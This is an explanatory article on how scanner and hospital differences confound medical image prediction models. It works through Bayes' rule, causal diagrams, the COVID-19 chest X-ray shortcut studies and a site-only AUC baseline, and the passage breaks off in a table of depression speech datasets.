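# Confounding by scanner and hospital in medical prediction models

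## How a scanner can come to predict a disease

Medical prediction models use an X-ray, a tissue slide or a patient's record to estimate how likely a diagnosis is. They learn from past examples, which often come from several hospitals. Confounding by scanner and hospital arises when those hospitals differ both in their equipment and in the proportion of their patients who have the disease. The equipment leaves traces in the data, and a model that picks them up can base its prediction partly on where the patient was examined. Its accuracy then lasts only as long as the same hospitals keep seeing the same kinds of patients.

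*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) includes an experiment on Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images of tissue, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. Images from one hospital have a pink cast, images from the other are more purple, and in the experiment's data the colour is correlated with the cancer. This could easily happen in practice if one hospital mostly did preventive examinations, and so produced mostly healthy slides, while the other specialised in treating breast cancer. A model trained on slides from both could then classify many of them correctly by colour, which depends on the laboratory equipment.

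### The basic terms

A *predictor*, or *model*, is a function learned from examples that turns an input into a probability of a diagnosis. For example, it might take a chest X-ray and return a 63% probability of pneumonia. The *label* is the diagnosis on record for an example, such as a biopsy result. It can differ from the true disease because laboratories and doctors make mistakes. The *site* is the hospital, department or individual scanner an example came from.

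*Prevalence* is the share of a group that has a disease. According to the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios*, the prevalence of primary open angle glaucoma, an eye disease, is about 2.5% in south Indians over 40. A patient from this group at a general eye clinic therefore has about a 2.5% chance of having the disease before any questions or examination.

The usual score for a model is the *AUC* (area under the curve). *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A melanoma model with an AUC of 0.9 ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless mole nine times out of ten. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are far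 too high.

An *internal test* scores the model on new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data. An *external test* uses cases from other hospitals. If a pneumonia model was trained on X-rays from Leeds and York, testing it on new X-rays from Leeds is internal and testing it on X-rays from Bristol is external.

A *spurious association* is a statistical link that holds in a dataset but does not come from the disease, and need not hold elsewhere. In one set of skin photographs, for instance, pictures with a ruler in them more often showed a malignant lesion. A *shortcut* is a spurious association that a trained model relies on, and a dataset can contain spurious associations that a particular model never uses. The rulers did become a shortcut. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) reports that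 the algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if a ruler lay next to it. The paper's other examples include the scanner model in hip fracture detection and the portable X-ray machine in pneumonia detection.

### Confounding without a treatment

The word *confounder* comes from research into causes. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives the textbook example of smoking and lung cancer. Both are more common in older people, so measuring the effect of smoking requires accounting for age. An effect here is the change in risk that an exposure or drug causes. A randomised trial isolates that effect by assigning treatment at random, so that neither age nor anything else influences who gets it.

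In a diagnostic model, which has no treatment effect to estimate, a confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the label. The standard example is the hospital, which influences the input through its equipment and protocols and the label through the patients who come to it. Kooi imagines two hospitals, one with only Siemens scanners and the other with only Philips. More people smoke near the first, so it sees more smoking-related lung nodules. Scanner make is then correlated with nodule type, although neither influences the other.

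The disease also affects the model's input, and the model is supposed to learn this link. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests checking the direction of the link by asking whether digitally editing the image before the label was assigned would have changed the label. Editing would not change a laboratory result, so in that case the disease is the cause and the image is the effect. It would change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, because the radiologist draws it from the image. This section covers only labels of the laboratory kind.

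Some epidemiologists would object to the word "confounding" here. In *Prediction or causality*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 180 observational studies, 47 of which aimed only to predict. Five of the 47 listed leftover confounding as a limitation, which the reviewers count as a mistake because a prediction model may use any variable that helps, causal or not. They are right about individual predictors. For example, a model can use grey hair to predict heart attacks even though it doesn't cause them.

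Researchers also want a prediction model to perform well in new patients, and confounding can prevent that. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the image and whose link with the target in the sample differs from its link in the population where the model will be used. On this definition, if a model is used only in the two hospitals whose data trained it, and neither changes its scanners or mix of patients, the hospital is not a confound, and letting the model use it improves the predictions. The hospital becomes a confound once somebody plans to use the model in a third hospital.

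*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (TU Darmstadt, 2024) notes that many machine learning papers use "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature itself, such as the ruler. In the causal sense used here, the hospital is the confounder and the pink cast is an effect of it.

### The odds of disease at a known site

Bayes' rule determines exactly how much the hospital should matter to a prediction, and it is easiest to state in odds. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a prevalence of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is its probability in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after seeing a finding equal the odds before, multiplied by the finding's likelihood ratio. Doctors use this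 formula for ordinary diagnostic tests, and *Diagnostic tests performance indices* works through an example.

Now split the input into two parts. Call the disease features *d* (a shadow on the lung) and the site features *s* (brightness, noise, the typeface of the text in the corner). Write *y* = 1 for disease and *y* = 0 for health. Bayes' rule for both parts together is

$$\frac{P(y{=}1\mid d,s)}{P(y{=}0\mid d,s)}=\frac{P(d,s\mid y{=}1)}{P(d,s\mid y{=}0)}\times\frac{P(y{=}1)}{P(y{=}0)}$$

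Suppose that *d* and *s* are independent given the label. That is, among diseased patients the marks of the scanner carry no information about how the disease looks, and likewise among healthy ones. The first fraction on the right then splits in two:

$$\frac{P(y{=}1\mid d,s)}{P(y{=}0\mid d,s)}=\frac{P(d\mid y{=}1)}{P(d\mid y{=}0)}\times\frac{P(s\mid y{=}1)}{P(s\mid y{=}0)}\times\frac{P(y{=}1)}{P(y{=}0)}$$

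The last two factors are Bayes' rule once more, for *s* alone, and they multiply to the odds of disease given the site features. If the site features reveal which hospital *h* the patient is in, those are simply the odds that follow from that hospital's prevalence π:

$$\text{odds of disease}=\text{likelihood ratio of }d\;\times\;\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}$$

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the general version, for any feature with a stable link to the label and any feature with an unstable one. Its formula is in logarithms, so the contributions of the two features add.

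The independence assumption often fails slightly. Kooi's smokers near the first hospital have a different mix of nodules, and a blurry scanner may hide small shadows. In such cases the likelihood ratio of the finding varies between hospitals. The formula has the same form but uses a separate likelihood ratio for each hospital.

### Two hospitals and then a third

In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients, and the disease has a prevalence of 30% at A and 2% at B. At both hospitals, a certain shadow on the X-ray appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The counts are as follows.

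| | Diseased | Healthy | Diseased, with shadow | Healthy, with shadow | Share diseased among those with shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Both together | 320 | 1,680 | 256 | 336 | 43% |

The formula gives the same figures. At hospital A the odds are 4 × 0.43 = 1.71, a probability of 63%. At hospital B they are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, or 7.5%. A model that can't tell the hospitals apart must start from the joint prevalence of 16% and arrives at 43%, which is too low for A and much too high for B.

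The best possible model for these two hospitals therefore relies heavily on the site. The prior odds at A are 21 times those at B, while the shadow multiplies the odds by only 4. If the scanners at A and B leave different marks, those marks move the prediction about five times as much as the shadow does, and a patient at A without the shadow (9.7%) gets a higher probability than a patient at B with it. So far, these probabilities are all correct for the patients in question.

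Then a third hospital, C, installs the model. C has the same prevalence as B but uses the same make of scanner as A. When a patient with the same shadow is scanned at C, the image has the same scanner marks as images from A, so the model gives a 63% probability of disease when the correct figure is 7.5%. Of 1,000 patients at C, 212 have the shadow and 16 of those have the disease, but the model predicts about 134 cases among the 212.

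Ignoring the site would lower the model's prediction at C from 63% to 43%, which is still far above the correct 7.5%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the general point that, in tasks where the label gives rise to the input, the best prediction depends on the local prevalence even if the disease looks identical everywhere. A method that requires the same predictor at every site therefore conflicts with Bayes' rule. Calculating the 7.5% requires both the likelihood ratio of the shadow and the prevalence at C, and the image supplies only the likelihood ratio.

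### The two conditions

Two things must both be true before a site can distort predictions in this way.

Recognising the scanner helps a model predict the disease only if prevalence differs between sites. If A and B both had a prevalence of 16%, their prior odds would be equal, and even a model that identified the scanner perfectly would have to base its prediction on the shadow alone.

The input also has to reveal the site. If the images from A and B were indistinguishable apart from the disease, the model would give the same 43% to every patient with the shadow at either hospital. Marks that only partly identify the site can still distort the prediction. Suppose the marks on an image make it 80% likely to have come from A. The starting prevalence is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%, and the shadow raises it to 56%, most of the way from 43% to 63%. Such marks may also be hard to avoid.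 *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain scans, found that the site was predictable even from a degraded version of the image.

When both conditions hold, a model can improve its training score by using the scanner as a shortcut, and training tends to find such shortcuts. The model receives images and labels but no instruction about which part of the image should matter. In an extreme example from Kooi, two makes of scanner are much easier to tell apart than sick and healthy patients, and each make goes with one diagnosis. The model can then score perfectly in training but get 50% on test cases where each diagnosis has an even mix of the two makes.

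The results of an experiment on artificial data in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* closely match the odds formula. The label was a coin flip. A stable feature agreed with it 75% of the time in every dataset, giving odds of 3 to 1. An unstable feature agreed with it 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in the other, giving average odds of about 4.7 to 1. When the two features disagreed in training, the best guess was therefore to follow the unstable one. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and a network trained in the ordinary way got 9.9% of cases right. A method designed to rely on the stable feature got 74.9% right. A real scanner's association with a disease rarely reverses so completely, but the mechanism is the same.

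### Why an ordinary held-out test does not expose the problem

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data before training and score the finished model on it. If they pool data from A and B, the held-out scans from A still come from A's scanner and have A's 30% disease rate, and those from B have B's scanner and 2% rate, so the shortcut works on them as it did in training.

Recognising the scanner improves a model's results on held-out patients from the same hospitals. In the example above, a model that uses only the shadow has an AUC of 0.80. A model that also recognises the scanner has an AUC of 0.89 on held-out patients from A and B, although it ranks patients within either hospital no better than the first model. The whole gain comes from comparing sick patients at A with healthy ones at B. The second model's probabilities also look well calibrated, since 63% of the held-out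 patients given a probability of 63% have the disease. A larger test set from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because it would only estimate the AUC of 0.89 more precisely.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* that a spurious association cannot be discovered from the training distribution alone, because any single distribution has one fixed relationship between label and input. They also construct a case in which the best model for the training data does worse than a rule that ignores the input when both are tested on data where the association has changed.

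Cleverer ways of splitting the same pool do not help. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, has the same weakness because it puts the test scanner into every training round, as *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) points out. This can affect the score much as a leak would, although it is not strictly a leak because no test labels enter the training. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) compares it to the familiar error of putting images of one patient in both the training and test sets. Testing on next year's patients from the same hospitals has the same problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* counts such a test as a form of external validation, but a patient who arrives at hospital A next year still goes through A's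 scanner.

At other hospitals, the scanner may no longer be linked to the disease, but for a long time few developers tested their models on cases from elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of image-reading algorithms had an external test. External tests are somewhat more common for risk scores. About a third of the studies in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, had one, and where a direct comparison was possible, the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1. A site shortcut could cause a fall of that size, but so could differences in laboratory ranges, coding habits or patients, and the AUC alone is not enough to tell which.

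External validation can also miss the worst errors. At hospital C every image carries the same scanner's marks, so the error multiplies every patient's odds by 21 and leaves their ranking unchanged. The AUC there is 0.80, as high as the shadow allows, but the model's probabilities imply about 210 diseased patients where there are 20. In a hospital that owns both makes and assigns patients to them at random, the error also changes the ranking, and the AUC drops to 0.65. A hospital with A's scanners and roughly A's prevalence would give the model an excellent external result even though it still relies on the shortcut.

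## Tracing how site enters both the data and the diagnosis

When a model's AUC falls at a new hospital, the people who gathered the data often know why. They can record what they know before training in a *causal diagram*, which joins named variables with arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first to a different value would change the likely values of the second, with everything else held constant.

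### Drawing the diagram

Castro and colleagues explain how to draw such a diagram for a set of medical images. The developer first lists everything that could have affected the images or labels, including unmeasured factors such as the patient's actual anatomy or the manufacturer's proprietary image processing. For most datasets, the list should include at least these variables.

| Variable | Usual arrows | What the arrows mean |
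|---|---|---|
| Scanner | scanner → image | The same patient would produce a different image on another machine |
| Protocol | protocol → image | Another view, dose or reconstruction setting would change the image |
| Department | department → scanner | Staff examine patients on the machine their department owns |
| Referral rule | rule → scanner; rule → stage of disease at the scan | Under another rule, some patients would go to another machine, or go later |
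| Labeller | labeller → label | Another doctor or program would record a different diagnosis for some of the same patients |
| Date | date → scanner; date → label; date → disease | Hospitals replace machines, diagnostic criteria change, and epidemics come and go |
| Patient group | group → disease; group → image | Older patients are ill more often, and their bodies look different on a scan |

Leaving an arrow out is also a claim, often a stronger one than drawing it. Most diagrams have no arrow from the scanner to the disease because using the MRI machine in room A instead of room B does not change a patient's risk, as Moyer and Golland (2021) point out in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*.

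The developer then looks for paths between the marks of the scanner and the label, following arrows in either direction. In the case of Kooi's smokers, who live near the hospital with the Siemens scanners, there is one:

```
scanner marks ← scanner ← hospital → patient mix → disease → label
```

This path is open, so the marks carry information about the label. Looking at one hospital at a time closes it. All the patients at the first hospital had a Siemens scan, so among them the scanner marks give no information about the nodules. Strictly speaking, the hospital does not make anyone smoke, and the neighbourhood determines both who smokes and which hospital they go to. Castro and colleagues leave the level of detail to the person drawing the diagram, and the path is open whether or not the diagram includes the neighbourhood.

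A path is closed if two arrows on it point into the same variable, called a *collider*. Restricting the data by the value of the collider opens the path, which can happen when a dataset includes only some patients.

### Which way the arrow between image and label points

Castro and colleagues call predicting a laboratory label *anticausal*, because the model predicts the disease from the image it caused. Predicting a label that somebody assigned by looking at the image is *causal*, because the image causes the label. With the same set of skin photographs, predicting the biopsy result is anticausal, while predicting whether a dermatologist called the mole suspicious is causal.

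The causal direction determines what should stay the same at a new hospital. In an anticausal task, the disease may look the same everywhere while its prevalence varies, so the correct probability must vary too, as it did between hospitals A, B and C. In a causal task, a radiologist who labels by the image alone gives the same image the same label however common the disease is, so a change in the mix of patients doesn't change the correct prediction. Castro and colleagues add the provisos that the training data must cover the kinds of images the new hospital produces, and that the model must be flexible enough, since one that is too simple can still pick up spurious associations.

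A change of labeller can break a causal task. If two hospitals grade the same image differently, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the grading differs, and the developer may need to have the images relabelled.

Many datasets mix the two directions. Programs often extract labels from radiologists' reports, and the radiologist may have known the patient's blood results. In *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) describe an example in ChestX-ray14, a collection of about 112,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For a substantial fraction of its images, a later reading of the image alone could not confirm the finding taken from the report.

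### Three places where the hospital can enter

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, classify the ways in which a dataset can tie a patient's group to the label. Their groups are mostly defined by age, sex or race, but they note that the same reasoning applies to patients in different places with different machines. In the notation used for the odds, where *d* stands for the disease features of an image and *s* for its site features, a dataset is free of bias if

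$$P(y\mid d,s)=P(y\mid d)$$

This condition means that once the disease features are known, the site features add no information about the diagnosis. Hospitals A and B violate it. For a patient with the shadow, the right-hand side is 43%, but the left-hand side is 63% or 7.5%, depending on the hospital.

An arrow from the hospital can break the equation at three points:

```
prevalence:    scanner marks ← hospital → disease → label
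presentation:  scanner marks ← hospital → look of the disease ← disease → label
annotation:    scanner marks ← hospital → label ← disease
```

The link at hospitals A and B is a *prevalence disparity*. Jones and colleagues give the example of a skin lesion dataset that contains the wrong share of cancers for some racial groups because the groups differ in their access to dermatologists. The same arrow can also be harmless. Age, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease everywhere, so a model for brain scans may properly use it.

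In a *presentation disparity*, the disease looks different between sites. Jones and colleagues imagine regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease in both regions, and a small shadow appears in 20% of healthy people. Where doctors refer early, 60% of diseased patients have a small shadow. Where they refer late, only 10% do, because most tumours have grown. The likelihood ratio of a small shadow is 3 in the first region and 0.5 in the second, so a patient with a small shadow has a 25% chance of disease in the first and about 5% in the second. Recognising the region helps the model even though prevalence is equal. The rule that site is informative only when prevalence differs therefore holds only if the disease looks the same at every site.

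In an *annotation disparity*, the patients and their disease may be identical but the hospitals record the diagnosis by different criteria.

Resampling the data can in principle correct a prevalence disparity, while an annotation disparity may require new labels. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for presentation disparities except collecting better data.

### Sicker patients go to particular machines

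Hospitals prefer to take chest X-rays with the patient standing and the beam passing from back to front. A patient who cannot leave the bed usually gets a front-to-back image, often from a portable machine. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that, in two COVID-19 datasets, the share of images with signs of the disease varied significantly with the view. In the Spanish dataset BIMCV-COVID19+, that share was lowest for the standing back-to-front view and among the highest for patients lying down.

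```
machine marks ← machine ← bedridden ← disease → label
```

Here the disease causes the association through a rule that staff follow. The rule makes the bedside machine's marks on the image evidence of pneumonia. Suppose 60% of pneumonia patients and 15% of other patients get that machine. Its marks then have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the shadow's in the earlier example. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone on the ward, the marks don't help distinguish pneumonia patients from other ward patients, but a model trained at the first hospital would still multiply every ward patient's odds of pneumonia by 4.

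Confounding can occur within a single hospital, so using data from one site does not necessarily avoid it. The diagram should include the department and the referral rule as well as the hospital.

### Hospitals record the same disease differently

```
scanner marks ← scanner ← hospital → labelling method → label
```

Jones and colleagues imagine a program, trained mostly on English text, that turns radiologists' reports into labels for chest X-rays. The program makes more mistakes on Spanish reports, so an image model trained on its labels can learn to associate scanners in Spanish-speaking hospitals with fewer diagnoses.

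Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, and the usual shadow appears in 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients. A patient with the shadow has a 31% chance of disease at either hospital. If the program misses 40% of the diseased patients at the second hospital, whether or not they have the shadow, only 18% of the patients with the shadow there have a positive label. A model that recognises the scanner will learn to predict 18% for these patients. That figure will look correct in an internal test, because the program missed cases in the test set as well.

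Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested whether the effect of such errors depends on how well the image reveals the group. They used eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic. For each, they changed the label of a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group to healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels. Models predicting sex had an AUC of 0.64 from photographs of the retina and 0.99 from one set of chest X-rays. Where the AUC for the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the model could not tell the groups apart and learned mostly from the correct labels. Where the group was easier to recognise, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy. The groups were defined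 by age, sex, race and skin type, not by hospital, but the mechanism does not depend on what defines the group.

The scanner can also influence the label through the doctor:

```
scanner → image → doctor's reading → label
```

Moyer and Golland note in a footnote to their remark about rooms A and B that the machine does not change the risk of disease, but may change the diagnosis a physician assigns after looking at its images. A blurry scanner hides small lung nodules, for instance, so radiologists who use it record fewer of them. The model then learns to associate blurry images with healthy people. Taking labels from a biopsy or a later, better scan would prevent this. Sending patients to machines at random would not, although it would remove any link between machine and disease that comes from the patient mix.

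### Patients enter the dataset by selection

Every dataset leaves some people out. Castro and colleagues classify this selection by what it depends on, and only some kinds create a new link between scanner and disease.

If curators keep every diseased patient and a random quarter of the healthy ones, the odds of disease become four times as high at every hospital. The probabilities are then too high for ordinary use, but the ratio of the odds between hospitals is unchanged. Developers also select by diagnosis when they balance the two classes for training. If curators select by the image alone, such as by discarding noisy scans, the correct prediction for any remaining image stays the same, though the model will have been trained on too few noisy scans.

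Scanner and disease can become correlated in a dataset when selection depends on both. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 1,000 patients to an old scanner and 1,000 to a new one, and 100 patients in each group have the disease. Diseased patients are scarce, so the curators keep all of them. They keep healthy patients only if their images pass a quality check, and 90% of images from the new scanner pass, compared with 30% from the old one. The dataset ends up with 100 diseased and 810 healthy patients from the new scanner (11% diseased), and 100 diseased and 270 healthy patients from the old one (27% diseased).

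```
scanner → image quality → included ← disease → label
```

Inclusion in the dataset is a collider because it depends on both scanner and disease. The two are unrelated in the hospital, but among the included patients the old scanner predicts disease. This association would not appear in the hospital's own records, so the developer has to ask about the inclusion rule.

### One source for the sick and another for the healthy

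The most extreme selection happens when somebody builds a dataset by looking for diseased patients in one place and healthy ones in another.

```
scanner marks ← source ← diagnosis
```

One source then has a prevalence of 100% and the other 0%. In the odds formula, the prior odds are infinite for the first and zero for the second, so no finding in the lungs can change the prediction. A model that identifies the source can therefore predict every label in this data without detecting any signs of the disease.

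This happened on a large scale in 2020, when researchers wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but few images were public. One widely used collection, which Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues list as Cohen/IEEE 8032 and others call GitHub-COVID, took its cases from websites, online publications and the PDFs of articles. It contained very few images without findings, so researchers added images of healthy patients or other kinds of pneumonia from older archives. Some used X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou. The youngest patient in the COVID-19 collection was 20, so a model could do well on such data by telling children from adults.

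DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the procedure to see what models learned from it. Their first dataset combined the 112,120 pre-pandemic images of ChestX-ray14 with 408 images from GitHub-COVID. Their second was meant to improve on this by taking both classes from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 images from PadChest and 1,596 from BIMCV-COVID19+. They trained neural networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on the other dataset.

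DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 for both models on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, losing about half of its margin over chance. The Valencia data did not help much, probably because date, hospital and view all still had a path to the label in the diagram. The PadChest images came from a single hospital between 2009 and 2017, while the COVID-19 images came from 11 hospitals in early 2020. Front-to-back views made up 58% of the COVID-19 images and under 5% of the PadChest images.

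DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations. They found the same gap in simpler models and in models tested with a stricter label, which counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. X-rays also carry a small marker for left or right, and its style differed between the sources. In one pair of images, the researchers copied the marker from the COVID-19 patient's image onto the other patient's, and the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

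Two other groups tested models on data from sources not used in training. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared COVID-19 with other pneumonias and cropped every image to the lungs so that models could not use text in the corners. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared COVIDx, a public dataset compiled from several collections, with data from Henry Ford Health in the United States. In the Henry Ford data, patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months and were labelled by a laboratory test.

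| Study | Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other images | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | GitHub-COVID, or Valencia 2020 | NIH archive, or Valencia 2009–2017 | 0.99 | 0.70–0.76 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Hannover | NIH archive | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Valencia 2020 | Valencia 2009–2017 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | COVIDx | COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
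| Zhang and colleagues | Henry Ford Health | Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the two training sets were similar in size and the same group tested both models on the same three outside datasets. The model with the worse internal score did much better on those datasets. The AUC of 0.38 is below chance, so the features associated with COVID-19 in training must have been more common among the other pneumonias in the new sources. Since the images showed only the lungs, those features were in the lung images themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in contrast and sharpness separated the two classes in COVIDx.

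An AUC of 1.00 should have raised suspicion. Many infected people never develop pneumonia, and their X-rays look normal, so a model that relies on signs of disease in the lungs cannot identify all of them.

The usual methods for weakening a shortcut compare sick and healthy patients within a source or keep the model from recognizing the source. Neither works here because the source and the diagnosis are the same variable. In a 2021 interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek called this "worst-case confounding". His co-author DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. A year into the pandemic, a systematic review found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut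 learning as a major reason.

### What resembles confounding

Different equipment alone does not make a confounder. A brain tumour model trained on images from a powerful 3-tesla research scanner may make more mistakes in a clinic with an ordinary 1.5-tesla machine, because the clinic's images will be of lower quality. Castro and colleagues call this *acquisition shift*.

```
hospital → scanner → image ← disease → label
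```

No arrow leads from the hospital to the disease or the label, so the model can't learn anything about the diagnosis from the scanner. It fails because the images are unfamiliar. Adding training images from the second scanner could solve that problem, whereas more images from hospitals A and B would only reinforce the shortcut.

The two often occur together, and a poor external result does not show which is responsible. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models trained on four large X-ray collections, none of them assembled by diagnosis as the COVID-19 data were. Each model did well on its own collection and worse on the others. For models trained on PadChest and tested on two American collections, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.5. This measure reflects how many of the patients a model flags are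 really ill, and its chance level equals the prevalence. It can therefore fall because a finding is rarer in the new collection, even if the model ranks patients as well as before.

Traces of treatment are another lookalike. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. According to an evaluation that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in ChestX-ray14 have chest drains, often with no other sign of the condition.

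```
disease → diagnosis → drain → image
```

Doctors insert the drain because of the diagnosis, and the causal diagram need not include the hospital. Doctors everywhere use drains, so the association may hold in an external test on archived images. It disappears in patients who have not yet been diagnosed, which is when a prediction is useful. The remedy is to check whether each feature existed before the diagnosis. The same check applies to patient records, where orders and their timing often follow from a doctor's suspicion.

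### Why the data cannot choose the diagram

Each of these diagrams calls for a different response, but in general no statistical test can identify the correct diagram. Jones and colleagues give pairs of medical examples in which the data look the same but one link is legitimate and the other is not. Jones and Glocker point out more generally that opposing causal models can always fit the same dataset.

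A small example shows how. Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays with these labels.

| | With shadow | Without shadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled diseased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Labelled healthy | 180 | 720 | 900 |

One explanation is that the labels are correct. The prevalence is 10%, and the shadow appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones.

Another possibility is that the hospital's old scanner shows the shadow in only half of diseased patients, and its doctors diagnose mostly from the image. In this case, 200 patients are ill. The doctors diagnose 100 of them and miss the other 100, 20 of whom have the shadow. The remaining 800 patients are healthy, and 160 of them, also 20%, have the shadow. Counting the patients by shadow and label gives the same table.

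The two explanations imply different risks for a patient without the shadow. If the labels are correct, the chance of disease is 20 in 740, or 2.7%. If the doctors missed half the cases, it is 100 in 740, or 13.5%. A model trained on these labels will predict 2.7% either way, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

Data from other hospitals can narrow the choice, but only with further assumptions, such as that the disease is equally common at each hospital. Kooi describes a similar difficulty with a lung nodule model that scored between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the make of scanner, and whose score also varied with nodule size. The scores alone could not show whether the scanners caused the differences or whether patients scanned on different makes had nodules of different sizes.

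The missing information is in the clinical workflow. Castro and colleagues recommend first reconstructing the full story of the dataset, then determining whether the image causes the label, looking for differences between the datasets, checking how patients were selected, and finally drawing the full diagram. Much of this requires asking staff. A radiographer knows which patients get the portable machine, and a hospital's coders know when the diagnostic criteria changed. In the example, it matters how the hospital's doctors decided that a patient was healthy. If they relied on the X-ray, a more reliable test on a random sample of the 900 patients labelled healthy would show whether the labels are correct. It would find no disease if they are, and disease in about one in nine patients if they are not.

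## Measuring how well site alone predicts the label

A developer can measure how well site alone predicts the label using only two columns of the dataset, each patient's site and label. The developer works out the prevalence at each site, scores each patient by the prevalence at their site, and calculates the AUC of those scores. If it is high, a model's high AUC on the same data is weak evidence that the model detects the disease.

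### The site-only baseline

The rule gives each patient a score equal to the prevalence at their site in the training data. In the earlier example, everyone at hospital A gets 0.30 and everyone at hospital B gets 0.02, whatever their X-rays look like. The AUC of this rule is called the *site-only baseline*.

For two sites, the baseline depends on two numbers. Let *a* be the share of all diseased patients who come from the high-prevalence site, and *b* the share of all healthy patients who come from it. Now pick a diseased and a healthy patient at random. The rule ranks them correctly if the diseased one comes from the high-prevalence site and the healthy one from the other, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*). If both come from the same site, their scores tie, and a tie counts as half a success. Adding the two parts gives

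$$\text{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

Hospital A has 300 of the 320 diseased patients (*a* = 0.94) and 700 of the 1,680 healthy ones (*b* = 0.42), so the baseline is 0.76.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the same result for any yes-or-no test. The AUC is the average of the test's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative). Here the "test" is whether the patient comes from hospital A. Muschelli also found that software handles ties inconsistently. On the same 169 observations, one command in the statistics program Stata returned 0.604 and another returned 0.364 because it counted ties as zero. At A and B, 43% of the pairs are ties, so a program that counts ties as zero would report a baseline of 0.55 instead of 0.76.

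With more than two sites, the developer ranks the sites by prevalence and counts pairs in the same way. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give the general formula. Write *P<sub>j</sub>* for the number of diseased people at site *j*, *N<sub>k</sub>* for the number of healthy people at site *k*, *p* for a site's prevalence, and *P* and *N* for the totals. Then

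$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{PN}\Big[\sum_{p_j>p_k}P_jN_k+\tfrac12\sum_{p_j=p_k}P_jN_k\Big]$$

They applied it to five collections of voice recordings that researchers use to train models to detect depression.

| Collection | Language | Speakers | With depression | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androids-Read | Italian | 112 | 58 | 52% |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 141 | 41 | 29% |
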